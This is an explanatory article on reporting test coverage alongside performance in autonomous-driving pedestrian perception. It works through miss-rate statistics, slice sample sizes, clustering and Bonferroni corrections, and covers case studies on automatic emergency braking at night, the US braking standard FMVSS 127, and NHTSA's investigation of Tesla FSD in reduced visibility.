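# Reporting test coverage alongside performance in autonomous-driving perception

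## What a perception test measures and what an average leaves out

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including the positions and speeds of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Most systems use some mix of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks interpret the data and produce a list of objects. Planning software uses this list to decide when to brake or steer, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian missing from the list.

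Developers test perception largely on recorded drives. People label the objects in the recordings, and a program compares the perception software's output with those labels. The result is usually a single score for the whole test set. How far that score applies depends on coverage, the degree to which the test data represent the conditions that a claim is about. Even a good score is weak evidence about night driving if the test set has hardly any night recordings. Some researchers therefore propose publishing each result with a coverage qualification, which states which conditions the data cover sufficiently and which they do not. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, calls this coverage-qualified evaluation.

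Test coverage matters more for neural networks than for conventional software. A network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples rather than written rules, and how it generalises from them is hard to inspect. Mori (2024), in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Darmstadt, warns that good results in two scenarios may not carry over to a scenario that lies between them. A test that omits a condition therefore leaves a gap in the evidence, even if the network performed well in similar conditions.

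### Scoring a detector

In a test of pedestrian detection, an annotator draws a box around each pedestrian in a camera image, and the detector proposes its own boxes, each with a confidence score. The evaluation program then matches proposals to pedestrians, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A proposal typically counts as correct if its IoU with a pedestrian's box is above 0.5.

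Suppose the annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together occupy 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and they match. If the error is 15 pixels, the IoU drops to 2,500/5,500, or 0.45, and they no longer match. The program then records two mistakes, a missed pedestrian and a false detection, although a planner might well have braked correctly using that box.

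A proposal that matches an annotated object is a true positive (TP), and a proposal that matches nothing is a false positive (FP). An annotated object that no proposal matches is a false negative (FN), or miss. Three rates follow from these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of proposals that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall.

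If an image contains five pedestrians and the detector draws six boxes, four of which match pedestrians, precision is 67%, recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

Precision and recall depend on how much confidence the detector must have before a box counts. Lowering that confidence threshold finds more pedestrians but produces more false alarms. To avoid picking one setting, benchmark designers vary the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, called the average precision (AP). *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure step by step. The mean of AP over object classes is the mean average precision (mAP), the headline figure on most leaderboards. The metric for COCO, a widely used image collection, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

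These scores are useful for ranking detectors, but a vehicle on the road runs one detector at one setting. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that average precision gives relatively little information about the absolute performance of any particular configuration. Mori similarly objects that the usual metrics describe average performance without setting a requirement that a detector must meet. The miss rate at the operating setting is easier to interpret for questions about safety, so the examples below use it.

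Even the miss rate depends on how the dataset's builders chose to label and score objects. In nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, annotators mark an object only if sensor points fall on it, and the benchmark matches objects by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU. The organisers of KITTI, an older German dataset, leave objects below a certain height in the image out of the evaluation. A pedestrian excluded by such a rule is never counted as a miss. Miss rates from two benchmarks may therefore differ because the detectors differ or because the benchmarks have different rules for which pedestrians to include.

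### Whether a test included a condition, and how well the system did in it

Engineers design a driving system for a particular set of conditions, such as certain road types, speeds, weather and times of day. This set is the system's operational design domain (ODD). A slice is a named subset of test data that shares a condition, such as pedestrians at night. The condition can concern the light, the weather, the object or the camera image itself. Slices differ from scenario categories, which are classes of driving situations, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead, and which have their own standard, ISO 34504.

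Exposure is how often a condition occurs on the road within the ODD, and data frequency is how often it occurs in the test data. The two can differ because test fleets drive where and when it suits the project, and because annotation is expensive, so dataset makers label only the scenes they consider representative or interesting. The labeled scenes may therefore contain too much or too little of a rare condition.

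Coverage describes what a test contained, and performance describes how well the system did on it. Foretellix, a company that makes verification software for automated vehicles, says people in the field regularly confuse the two. Its *AV coverage and performance metrics* gives the example of an overtaking manoeuvre that engineers have run 2,000 times in simulation. In 500 runs the overtaking was on the right, and in 90 the speed was between 70 and 80 km/h, but no run combined the two. The engineers can have excellent results from all 2,000 runs and still know nothing about overtaking on the right at that speed, because each condition looks adequately tested on its own and only the combination is missing. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and most test sets will contain few or no examples of many of them.

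A missing slice is one with no examples, and such slices occur in ordinary research. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) uses a benchmark of 85 nuScenes scenes, 59 of them from a single district of Singapore. None of the 85 is at night or in rain. The other 765 scenes in the same pool include 99 at night and 165 in rain, and the study reports further results on 228 test scenes from that larger group. A reader who saw only a score from the 85 scenes could not tell that it covered only dry daylight.

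Undercovered slices, which have some examples but too few to support the claim someone wants to make, are more common than missing slices. A slice can have any combination of coverage and performance. A bad result on a well-covered slice is useful because developers then know what to fix. A good result on a handful of examples is more misleading, because it looks the same in a report as a good result on thousands.

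### What goes into the average

An aggregate miss rate is a weighted mean. If the slices do not overlap and together make up the whole test set, then

overall miss rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where r is the miss rate in each slice and w is the slice's share of the pedestrians in the test. The weights add up to 1. Nobody chooses them explicitly in an ordinary evaluation; they are whatever the data collection happened to produce.

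Consider a test set with 9,800 pedestrians by day and 200 at night. A detector misses 2% of the daytime pedestrians (196) and 30% of those at night (60), so overall it misses 256 of 10,000, or 2.6%. That figure is correct when one pedestrian in fifty appears at night. But if night accounts for 20% of the pedestrians the vehicle meets in service, and the day and night miss rates stay the same, the overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, nearly three times the published figure.

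For the reweighting to be valid, the exposure figure must be based on pedestrians met rather than hours driven, because a street has fewer people on it at two in the morning than at noon. The 200 night-time pedestrians must also resemble those the vehicle will meet. If they all stood under street lamps, the 30% figure can't be applied to unlit roads. Reweighting also requires a test result for each condition being weighted. If the test set had contained no night scenes, the night-time miss rate could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the overall rate anywhere between 1.6% and 21.6%.

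If the weights are sound, the aggregate is a good estimate of how many pedestrians a fleet's detectors will miss, on average, out of those the fleet encounters. It uses all the data, so its statistical error is small, and it allows a fair comparison of two detectors intended for the same service. A developer who looked only at slices would lack that overall estimate and could spend a year working on a condition that rarely arises.

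An aggregate score cannot show where the failures occur. Suppose a new software release doubles the night-time miss rate to 60% and lowers the daytime rate from 2% to 1.4%. The detector now misses 120 people at night and 137 by day, a total of 257, compared with 256 before. A team that monitors only the overall score on this test set would conclude that the release changed nothing.

A miss rate also counts every miss equally, regardless of severity. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement adds one to the count, as does missing a child stepping off the kerb ten metres ahead. Some evaluators weight misses by severity, but the result is still a single number in which good performance on many easy cases can offset a serious weakness.

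Detectors' miss rates differ between slices by amounts that matter. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors by day and by night and found significantly higher miss rates at night. The detectors also had a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults, and the difference between those groups grew after dark, from 22.45% to 25.48%. Splitting the data by light alone, or by age alone, would not have shown that the age gap widens at night. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight models on pedestrians in various poses and found that hiding the lower body harmed detection more than hiding the upper body or head, which is a concern because parked cars hide legs. In their comparison, the detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest differences between groups, but only the slice results could establish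 that.

Some researchers already report results this way. The survey *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (2024) has separate columns for the all-day, daytime and night-time miss rates of detectors that combine several kinds of camera image. The columns show how performance differs between these conditions, but a reader still needs to know how many pedestrians each miss rate is based on.

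### How much evidence a slice needs

Suppose a detector finds all 20 pedestrians in a slice. The observed miss rate is zero, but a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would also get through 20 independent examples without a miss about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ is 0.36. The natural question is how bad the detector could be before a clean run became implausible. If p is the true miss rate, the chance of no misses in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

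p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector finds all 20 pedestrians in a slice, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 14%, so the perfect score is compatible with a detector that misses one pedestrian in eight. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 examples without a miss. With no misses in n examples, the bound is approximately 3/n.

If the detector misses once, the evaluator needs 473 examples instead of 299 to support the same claim, and if it misses twice, 628. Even a detector whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 examples without a miss. The power of a test is the chance that a good enough system passes it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sizes its samples for a power of at least 80%, which is a more realistic basis for a test plan than the minimum of 299.

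When there are misses, the report should give an interval around the observed miss rate. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed miss rate and n is the number of examples. It works for large samples but is unreliable for small ones. With no misses in 20 examples, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the miss rate is known exactly. With one miss in 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a miss rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examined this formula for tests of language models, but the mathematics is the same for any series of hits and misses. In the paper's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 examples.

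Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. It computes the standard error from the candidate rate, not the observed one, so the interval never shrinks to zero width. For one miss in 20, it runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. They advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, because it is wider than necessary, though some evaluators may prefer a wider interval in a safety argument. The upper bounds given above for clean runs use the Clopper–Pearson method.

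In the night slice from the worked example, the detector missed 60 of 200 pedestrians, a rate of 30% with a Wilson interval of 24% to 37%. The interval is wide, but night is still clearly much worse than day. If the slice had contained only 20 pedestrians and the detector had missed 6, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from 15% to 52%. The thousands of daytime pedestrians would not narrow this interval. Bowyer and colleagues make the general point that a large benchmark does not justify treating one of its parts as a large sample.

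### Pedestrians who share a frame

All the figures so far assume independent examples, but pedestrians in driving data are rarely independent. Ten people waiting at the same crossing appear in the same image, under the same street lamp and through the same dirty lens. If the detector misses one of them, it is more likely to miss the others, so these ten pedestrians provide less information than ten from different streets.

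Survey statisticians express the loss as the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of examples in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Let the 200 night-time pedestrians come from 20 frames with ten people in each, and let ρ be 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 200 pedestrians are worth about 54 independent ones. The interval for the night-time miss rate widens from 24–37% to roughly 19–43%.

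When ρ = 0, clustering does not reduce the effective sample size, and when ρ = 1, each frame counts as one observation, so the effective sample size is 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error, a related correction, as a sliding scale between these two cases. The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. In small-sample simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from both the ordinary formula and its clustered version contained the true value less often than they should.

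Frames are clustered because cameras record video. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and contributes around 40 annotated frames, which show largely the same people and buildings. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that how the data came about should determine the unit of analysis, so if someone first sampled clusters and then items within them, the analysis has to account for the clusters. Recorded drives fit that description. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) follows this logic with 6,019 validation frames from 150 scenes. To obtain an interval, the study draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, keeps all evaluated frames of each, recalculates the metric, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 values reflects the variation between scenes.

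Counting scenes instead of frames can make a slice of the test data much smaller. In its evaluation by sequence, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) divides the same 150 scenes into separate parts for selection and testing and counts each scene as one unit, which leaves 9 to 12 rain scenes in each part. At about 40 frames per scene, that is still several hundred frames of rain, which could look like enough data in a table. But if an evaluator recorded only whether the detector missed anyone in each scene, and found no misses, the 95% upper bound on the share of rain scenes with a miss would still be 28% for 9 scenes or 22% for 12.

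The correlation also depends on why the detector fails. *The missing link* (2021) develops a safety case for perception, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contrasts two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. If falling rain disturbs the sensor, one can treat the errors in successive frames as independent, but if the car's paintwork reflects the signal badly, the error persists in every frame until the car has passed. A planner can compensate for an isolated error by comparing several frames, but this does not work for a persistent one. Correlation therefore makes the failure more dangerous and also weakens the statistical evidence.

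### Checking many slices at once

Evaluating by slices involves many tests, each with its own chance of error. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 slices for a miss rate above the permitted limit and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. If every slice's miss rate is exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk of false reassurance also grows with the number of slices. Each of the 20 slices' 95% upper confidence bounds can be too low, so the confidence that all 20 hold is far below 95%.

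The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 slices each test runs at 0.25% instead of 5%. The correction remains valid when the tests are not independent, which matters here, since a pedestrian can be at night and half hidden and far away all at once. It costs data:

| Tolerated miss rate | Examples without a miss, one slice | Examples without a miss in each of 20 slices |
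|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,912 |

All the entries refer to independent examples, so a design effect of 3.7 would multiply them by 3.7.

A correction for 20 tests is valid only if the engineer ran just 20 tests. An engineer who searches hundreds of combinations of conditions and reports the worst has made hundreds of comparisons, and some of the apparent weak spots will be due to chance. Such searches are a sensible way to find candidates for repair, but the engineer needs fresh data to confirm them. The team can avoid uncounted comparisons by naming slices before the test, on safety grounds.

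### How much is enough

Published estimates of how much data perception testing requires differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because they are meant to support different claims. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines whether testing redundant subsystems separately could reduce the data needed to prove that perception outperforms humans. Even when the subsystems' failures correlate at only 0.01, it estimates that the proof would require roughly 1.5 billion to 23 trillion frames. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* separately bounds how often obstacles occur and how often perception fails on one, and describes the resulting sample sizes as practically manageable. One of its examples sets the tolerated failure probability at 0.001.

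A tolerated rate can be derived from a safety target for the whole vehicle. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from the frequency of severe accidents among human drivers on motorways. It then uses the probability that a perception error occurs in a situation where it causes harm to calculate a limit for perception, which is a rate of severe misses below 10⁻⁴. If this means misses per independent example, the last row of the table applies and the evaluator needs about 30,000 clean examples. The derivation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, which may not hold, according to the paper, because a faster vehicle has to see farther. A different ODD would produce a different limit.

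Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the claim it has to support and the harm a miss would cause. Twenty examples without a miss are enough to reject the claim that a detector misses half of all pedestrians at night, but far too few to show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. A slice in which a miss would cause a few seconds of awkward braking can have a looser bound on its miss rate than a slice in which a miss would kill someone, even if both have the same exposure. For each slice, the developer or a regulator has to choose the claim, the tolerable miss rate and the required confidence before the results are in. If those choices are recorded, other people can check whether the label "sufficiently covered" fits the data.

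## Automatic braking for pedestrians by day and by night

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect people in a car's path. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. It is a driver-assistance feature, not a self-driving system, and carmakers have sold it long enough for researchers to measure its effect in crash records. Cicchino (2022) measured this effect in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. She found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with the feature, but no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

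### How the study compared cars

Cicchino chose models from 2017 to 2020 on which pedestrian AEB was optional, to compare cars of the same model with and without it. The data came from 12 makes of car and from police crash records in 18 states. Her full report appears in the *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) that IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), sent to the US road safety regulator.

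Of the 1,483 pedestrian crashes, 454 involved cars with AEB and 1,029 involved cars without it. Cars with AEB had 24.0 crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. The two groups may have had different drivers in different places, so Cicchino adjusted for driver age and gender, state, year, headlight quality and model. After the adjustment, the reduction was 27%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 38%.

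Insurance records show how long a car was insured but not how much of that time it spent on dark roads. To compare conditions, Cicchino used a second method, quasi-induced exposure, and counted how often other vehicles hit the same cars from behind. Pedestrian AEB should have no effect on those crashes, so their number can serve as a measure of how much each group drove in each condition. Suppose that after dark, cars with AEB have 30 pedestrian crashes and cars without it have 40, and each group is hit from behind 1,000 times. The odds ratio is (30/1,000) / (40/1,000) = 0.75, a reduction of 25%.

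Police in some states do not record all the necessary details, which left 646 pedestrian crashes for this analysis. The overall odds ratio happened to be 0.75 here too, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.95. Cicchino then divided the crashes in three ways:

| Condition | Share of the 646 crashes | Odds ratio with AEB | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 59% | 0.68 | 0.51–0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 30% | 0.67 | 0.44–1.01 |
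| Dark without street lighting | 11% | 1.32 | 0.75–2.33 |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | 34% | 0.68 | 0.45–1.02 |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 37% | 0.66 | 0.46–0.95 |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | 21% | 0.78 | 0.55–1.19 |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | 8% | 1.32 | 0.70–2.50 |
| Car not turning | 70% | 0.66 | 0.51–0.87 |
| Car turning | 30% | 1.10 | 0.71–1.68 |

Unlit roads at night have little influence on the overall result because they account for only 11% of the crashes, but they matter much more for deaths. According to the petition, 14% of all US pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without lighting, but 36% of the fatal ones did. A system that prevented a third of crashes in lit conditions and none in unlit darkness, regardless of severity, would prevent about 29% of all pedestrian crashes but only 21% of fatal ones.

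The study had too few deaths to analyse separately. For crashes that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian, the two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, and neither was statistically significant. When Cicchino left out unlit roads at night, the estimates rose to 33% and 30%, though their intervals were still wide.

The 27% average also understates how well AEB did in easier conditions. When crashes on unlit roads, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or involving a turning car were excluded, the reduction in the crash rate was 49%. That figure probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because it leaves out the conditions with the worst estimates.

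### "No effect was shown" and "there is no effect"

The estimate for unlit roads at night is based on about 71 crashes. The odds ratio is 1.32, an increase of about a third in the odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB, but the interval runs from 0.75 to 2.33. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 25% reduction, which would be about as good as the average effect across all conditions, to more than a doubling. The study cannot establish that AEB has no effect on unlit roads.

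IIHS overstated the result when it publicised it. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported no difference in crash risk on unlit roads between cars with and without AEB, and the petition likewise stated that AEB does not reduce the risk there. Cicchino wrote more carefully in the abstract that there was no evidence of effectiveness.

Her data do support a narrower conclusion, that AEB worked less well on unlit roads than in daylight. She tested this difference directly and found a p-value of 0.03, meaning that if the true effects were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The odds ratio for roads with limits of 50 mph or more is also 1.32, but the evidence of a problem there is weaker, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.16 for the differences from lower limits.

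Even the finding about darkness isn't conclusive on its own. Cicchino reported six comparisons of this kind, and none has a p-value below about 0.008, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction. In her favour, she chose light, speed and turning because earlier tests or fatality figures had already suggested they mattered.

More crashes would narrow the interval. If AEB really prevented a quarter of pedestrian crashes on unlit roads, a study of this design would need about 560 such crashes, eight times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This assumes that the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of crashes.

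The newest cars in the study date from 2020, so its results describe older systems. A newer field estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US regulator pool data on models from 2015 to 2023. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports a statistically significant 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 27% in Cicchino's study, because MITRE, which operates the partnership, counted only frontal crashes involving a single vehicle and included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. The 9% is an average, so it could conceal weak performance in some conditions, as the 27% did.

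### Testing in the dark

When Cicchino published her results, IIHS rated pedestrian AEB only in daylight. Nearly half of the 2021 systems it tested earned the top rating, "superior", but a buyer could not tell from the rating whether a car would brake for a pedestrian after dark.

To prepare a night rating, IIHS ran its daylight test on eight small SUVs in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. On the daytime scale, performance generally fell from "superior" to "advanced", the next rating down, with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. A Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone did equally well in light and darkness but had the worst daytime result of the eight, so a small gap between day and night does not by itself show that a system is good. The Toyota C-HR had the best low-beam result even when fitted with poor headlights, which suggests that existing technology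 could do much better in the dark.

IIHS then introduced an official night test. The car approaches at up to 25 mph when a dummy crosses the road and at up to 37 mph when the dummy stands in the lane. The first ratings covered 2022 models. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* lists the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder and Toyota Camry among the cars it rated superior. None of the cars rated advanced avoided the dummy in the 37 mph test. In the other tests, most of them avoided it with high beams but struggled with low beams. Some cars that received no credit barely slowed in several tests.

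These results show that a "night" result averages over headlight settings. A larger analysis of IIHS tests, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (2024), used 5,894 trials of 212 vehicles. On average, the systems braked later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams.

Newer cars seem to do better. The motoring organisation AAA repeated its 2019 night-time test, in which an adult dummy crosses in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. Carey reports in AAA's announcement that the cars avoided the dummy in none of the tests in 2019 and in 60% in 2025. The later figure comes from only four models, which The BRAKE Report's *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Systems Improve* identifies as a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. Runs of the same car are clustered, like frames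 from one drive, so 60% is only a rough guide to how other models would do.

### The US braking standard

In March 2022, IIHS and HLDI petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require pedestrian AEB that works in all light conditions. NHTSA had already proposed night tests for its consumer ratings, but carmakers can still sell cars that rate badly. Under a federal safety standard, they must certify that each new vehicle complies.

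In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which covers automatic braking in new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* says that a vehicle must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph, and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. A carmaker therefore cannot offset a failure in the dark with good results by day. The pedestrian requirement largely excludes faster roads, although 18% of US pedestrian deaths in 2019 were on unlit roads with limits of 50 mph or more, according to Cicchino's report.

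The standard is law, but as of late 2026, most manufacturers have until September 1, 2029 to comply, and small ones have a year longer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard, and has not ruled.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, explains that the existing deadlines stand unless NHTSA completes the rulemaking, although some trade publications described the extension as final. The agency based its proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year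 Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from poor results in low light. NHTSA sees them as a reason to give engineers more time, because manufacturers could not legally sell cars that fail. But pedestrians on dark roads also have the most to gain from the standard. The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths in 2020 happened in darkness, up from 71% in 2010.

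### Reflective clothing

Reporting day and night results separately would still miss a problem that IIHS researchers found in a later experiment. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the left or right.

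The researchers tested with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux. US highway guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. They dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in these positions help human drivers recognise a walking person.

The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials, but that average describes none of them. The Honda collided in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The effect of clothing also differed between cars:

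- The Honda slowed for a mannequin in black or white clothing when there was street lighting. It did not slow in any trial with the reflective jacket or the strips.
- With the mannequin in black, the Mazda reduced its speed by 31% on average at 10 lux and by 84% at 20 lux. With the strips it did not slow at any light level.
- The Subaru avoided the mannequin in every trial but one, in which the mannequin wore the strips.

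More light therefore helped the Mazda when the pedestrian wore one outfit but made no difference with another. Separate tables for light and clothing would not show this. Researchers also have to think of clothing as a condition worth testing, and Cicchino's analysis had no variable for it.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person. They also suspect that standardised test mannequins encourage carmakers to design for a narrow range of appearances. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not test them. With only three cars and at most three trials per combination, the researchers made no statistical inferences. They also stopped testing a combination early when a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly braked almost to a halt. The 59% therefore depends partly on their test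 plan and is not an estimate of collisions on the road.

Road workers' safety clothing has reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric rather than black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether this would avoid the problem. AAA's 2025 tests included a high-visibility outfit like those worn by roadside assistance crews, and its effect at night also varied between cars. A good result with ordinary clothes therefore doesn't show that a car will brake for someone in safety clothing.

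### Separating perception from braking and driving

Crash rates do not directly measure how often a system fails to detect pedestrians. A car may detect a pedestrian in time but be travelling too fast to stop, or the driver may brake before AEB has to act. The software may also be designed to delay or withhold braking in some situations. Cicchino suggests that this could explain the poor results for turning cars, because it is hard to judge whether a driver who is already steering will avoid the collision. Engineers also have to limit false alarms, since drivers may switch off a system that brakes without reason.

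Headlights also complicate the field results. More than 70% of the crash-involved cars with AEB also had high-beam assist, which switches between high and low beams automatically, while most of those without AEB lacked it. Cicchino could not fully separate the effects of the two features, so some of the apparent benefit of AEB on lit roads after dark may have come from better headlight use.

Track tests remove some of these uncertainties. When the same car stops for a mannequin by day but hits it in the dark at the same speed, differences in drivers or brakes cannot explain the result, and the most likely cause is perception. An engineer still needs the system's internal detections, as well as the test outcome, to determine whether the sensors missed the mannequin, detected it too late, or detected it with too little confidence for the software to brake.

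## Tesla's camera-based driving system in glare, fog and dust

Police usually record whether a crash happened in the dark, so Cicchino could compare automatic braking by day and by night. Sun glare, fog and dust are harder to study because they may last only a few minutes and public statistics do not show how far cars drive in them. NHTSA faces this difficulty in its investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads. Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla states in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the driver must actively supervise it.

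NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, covering about 2.4 million Teslas. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million. NHTSA has to take this step before it can pursue a recall (Just Auto, 2026), but it can also close the case when the analysis ends (Electrek, 2026). The analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and by early December there was no public sign of a recall or a closure. An investigation is not a finding of defect, and NHTSA refers to an "alleged defect".

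### Recognising that the cameras cannot see

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. As part of the change, it sent cars a software update with a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver. The alleged defect is that this software fails to detect the impairment or fails to warn the driver appropriately.

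A late warning can be as useless as no warning. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 104 metres to stop. To avoid a stationary car by braking, the driver would need the warning at least 3.6 seconds before reaching the car, and probably earlier if they had been relying on FSD to watch the road.

A degradation detector has its own miss rate, the share of impaired views it treats as normal, and can also raise false alarms. In its July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the company's efforts to reduce false alarms led to more misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

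The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne dust or a light source that stops the system from classifying objects properly. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A good result at night or in rain would therefore not answer NHTSA's question.

### What NHTSA has reported

The first investigation began with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, and one of them allegedly caused an injury, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

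By March 2026 the count had risen to nine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first investigation, lists Tesla as the source for two of the nine and media reports or the Standing General Order as the source for the other seven. The order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. The summary lists one death and one injured person but two "injury incidents", probably because it counts the fatal crash as one of them. Some news reports count one fatal crash and two injury crashes.

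In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar environments, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Object detection had therefore failed at the same time as the software meant to warn of such failures. The opening summary of NHTSA's engineering analysis lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

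Tesla began working on an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it under the order. Tesla found in its own analysis that the update, if installed, may have affected three of the nine incidents, and it did not identify an effect in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns extend to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

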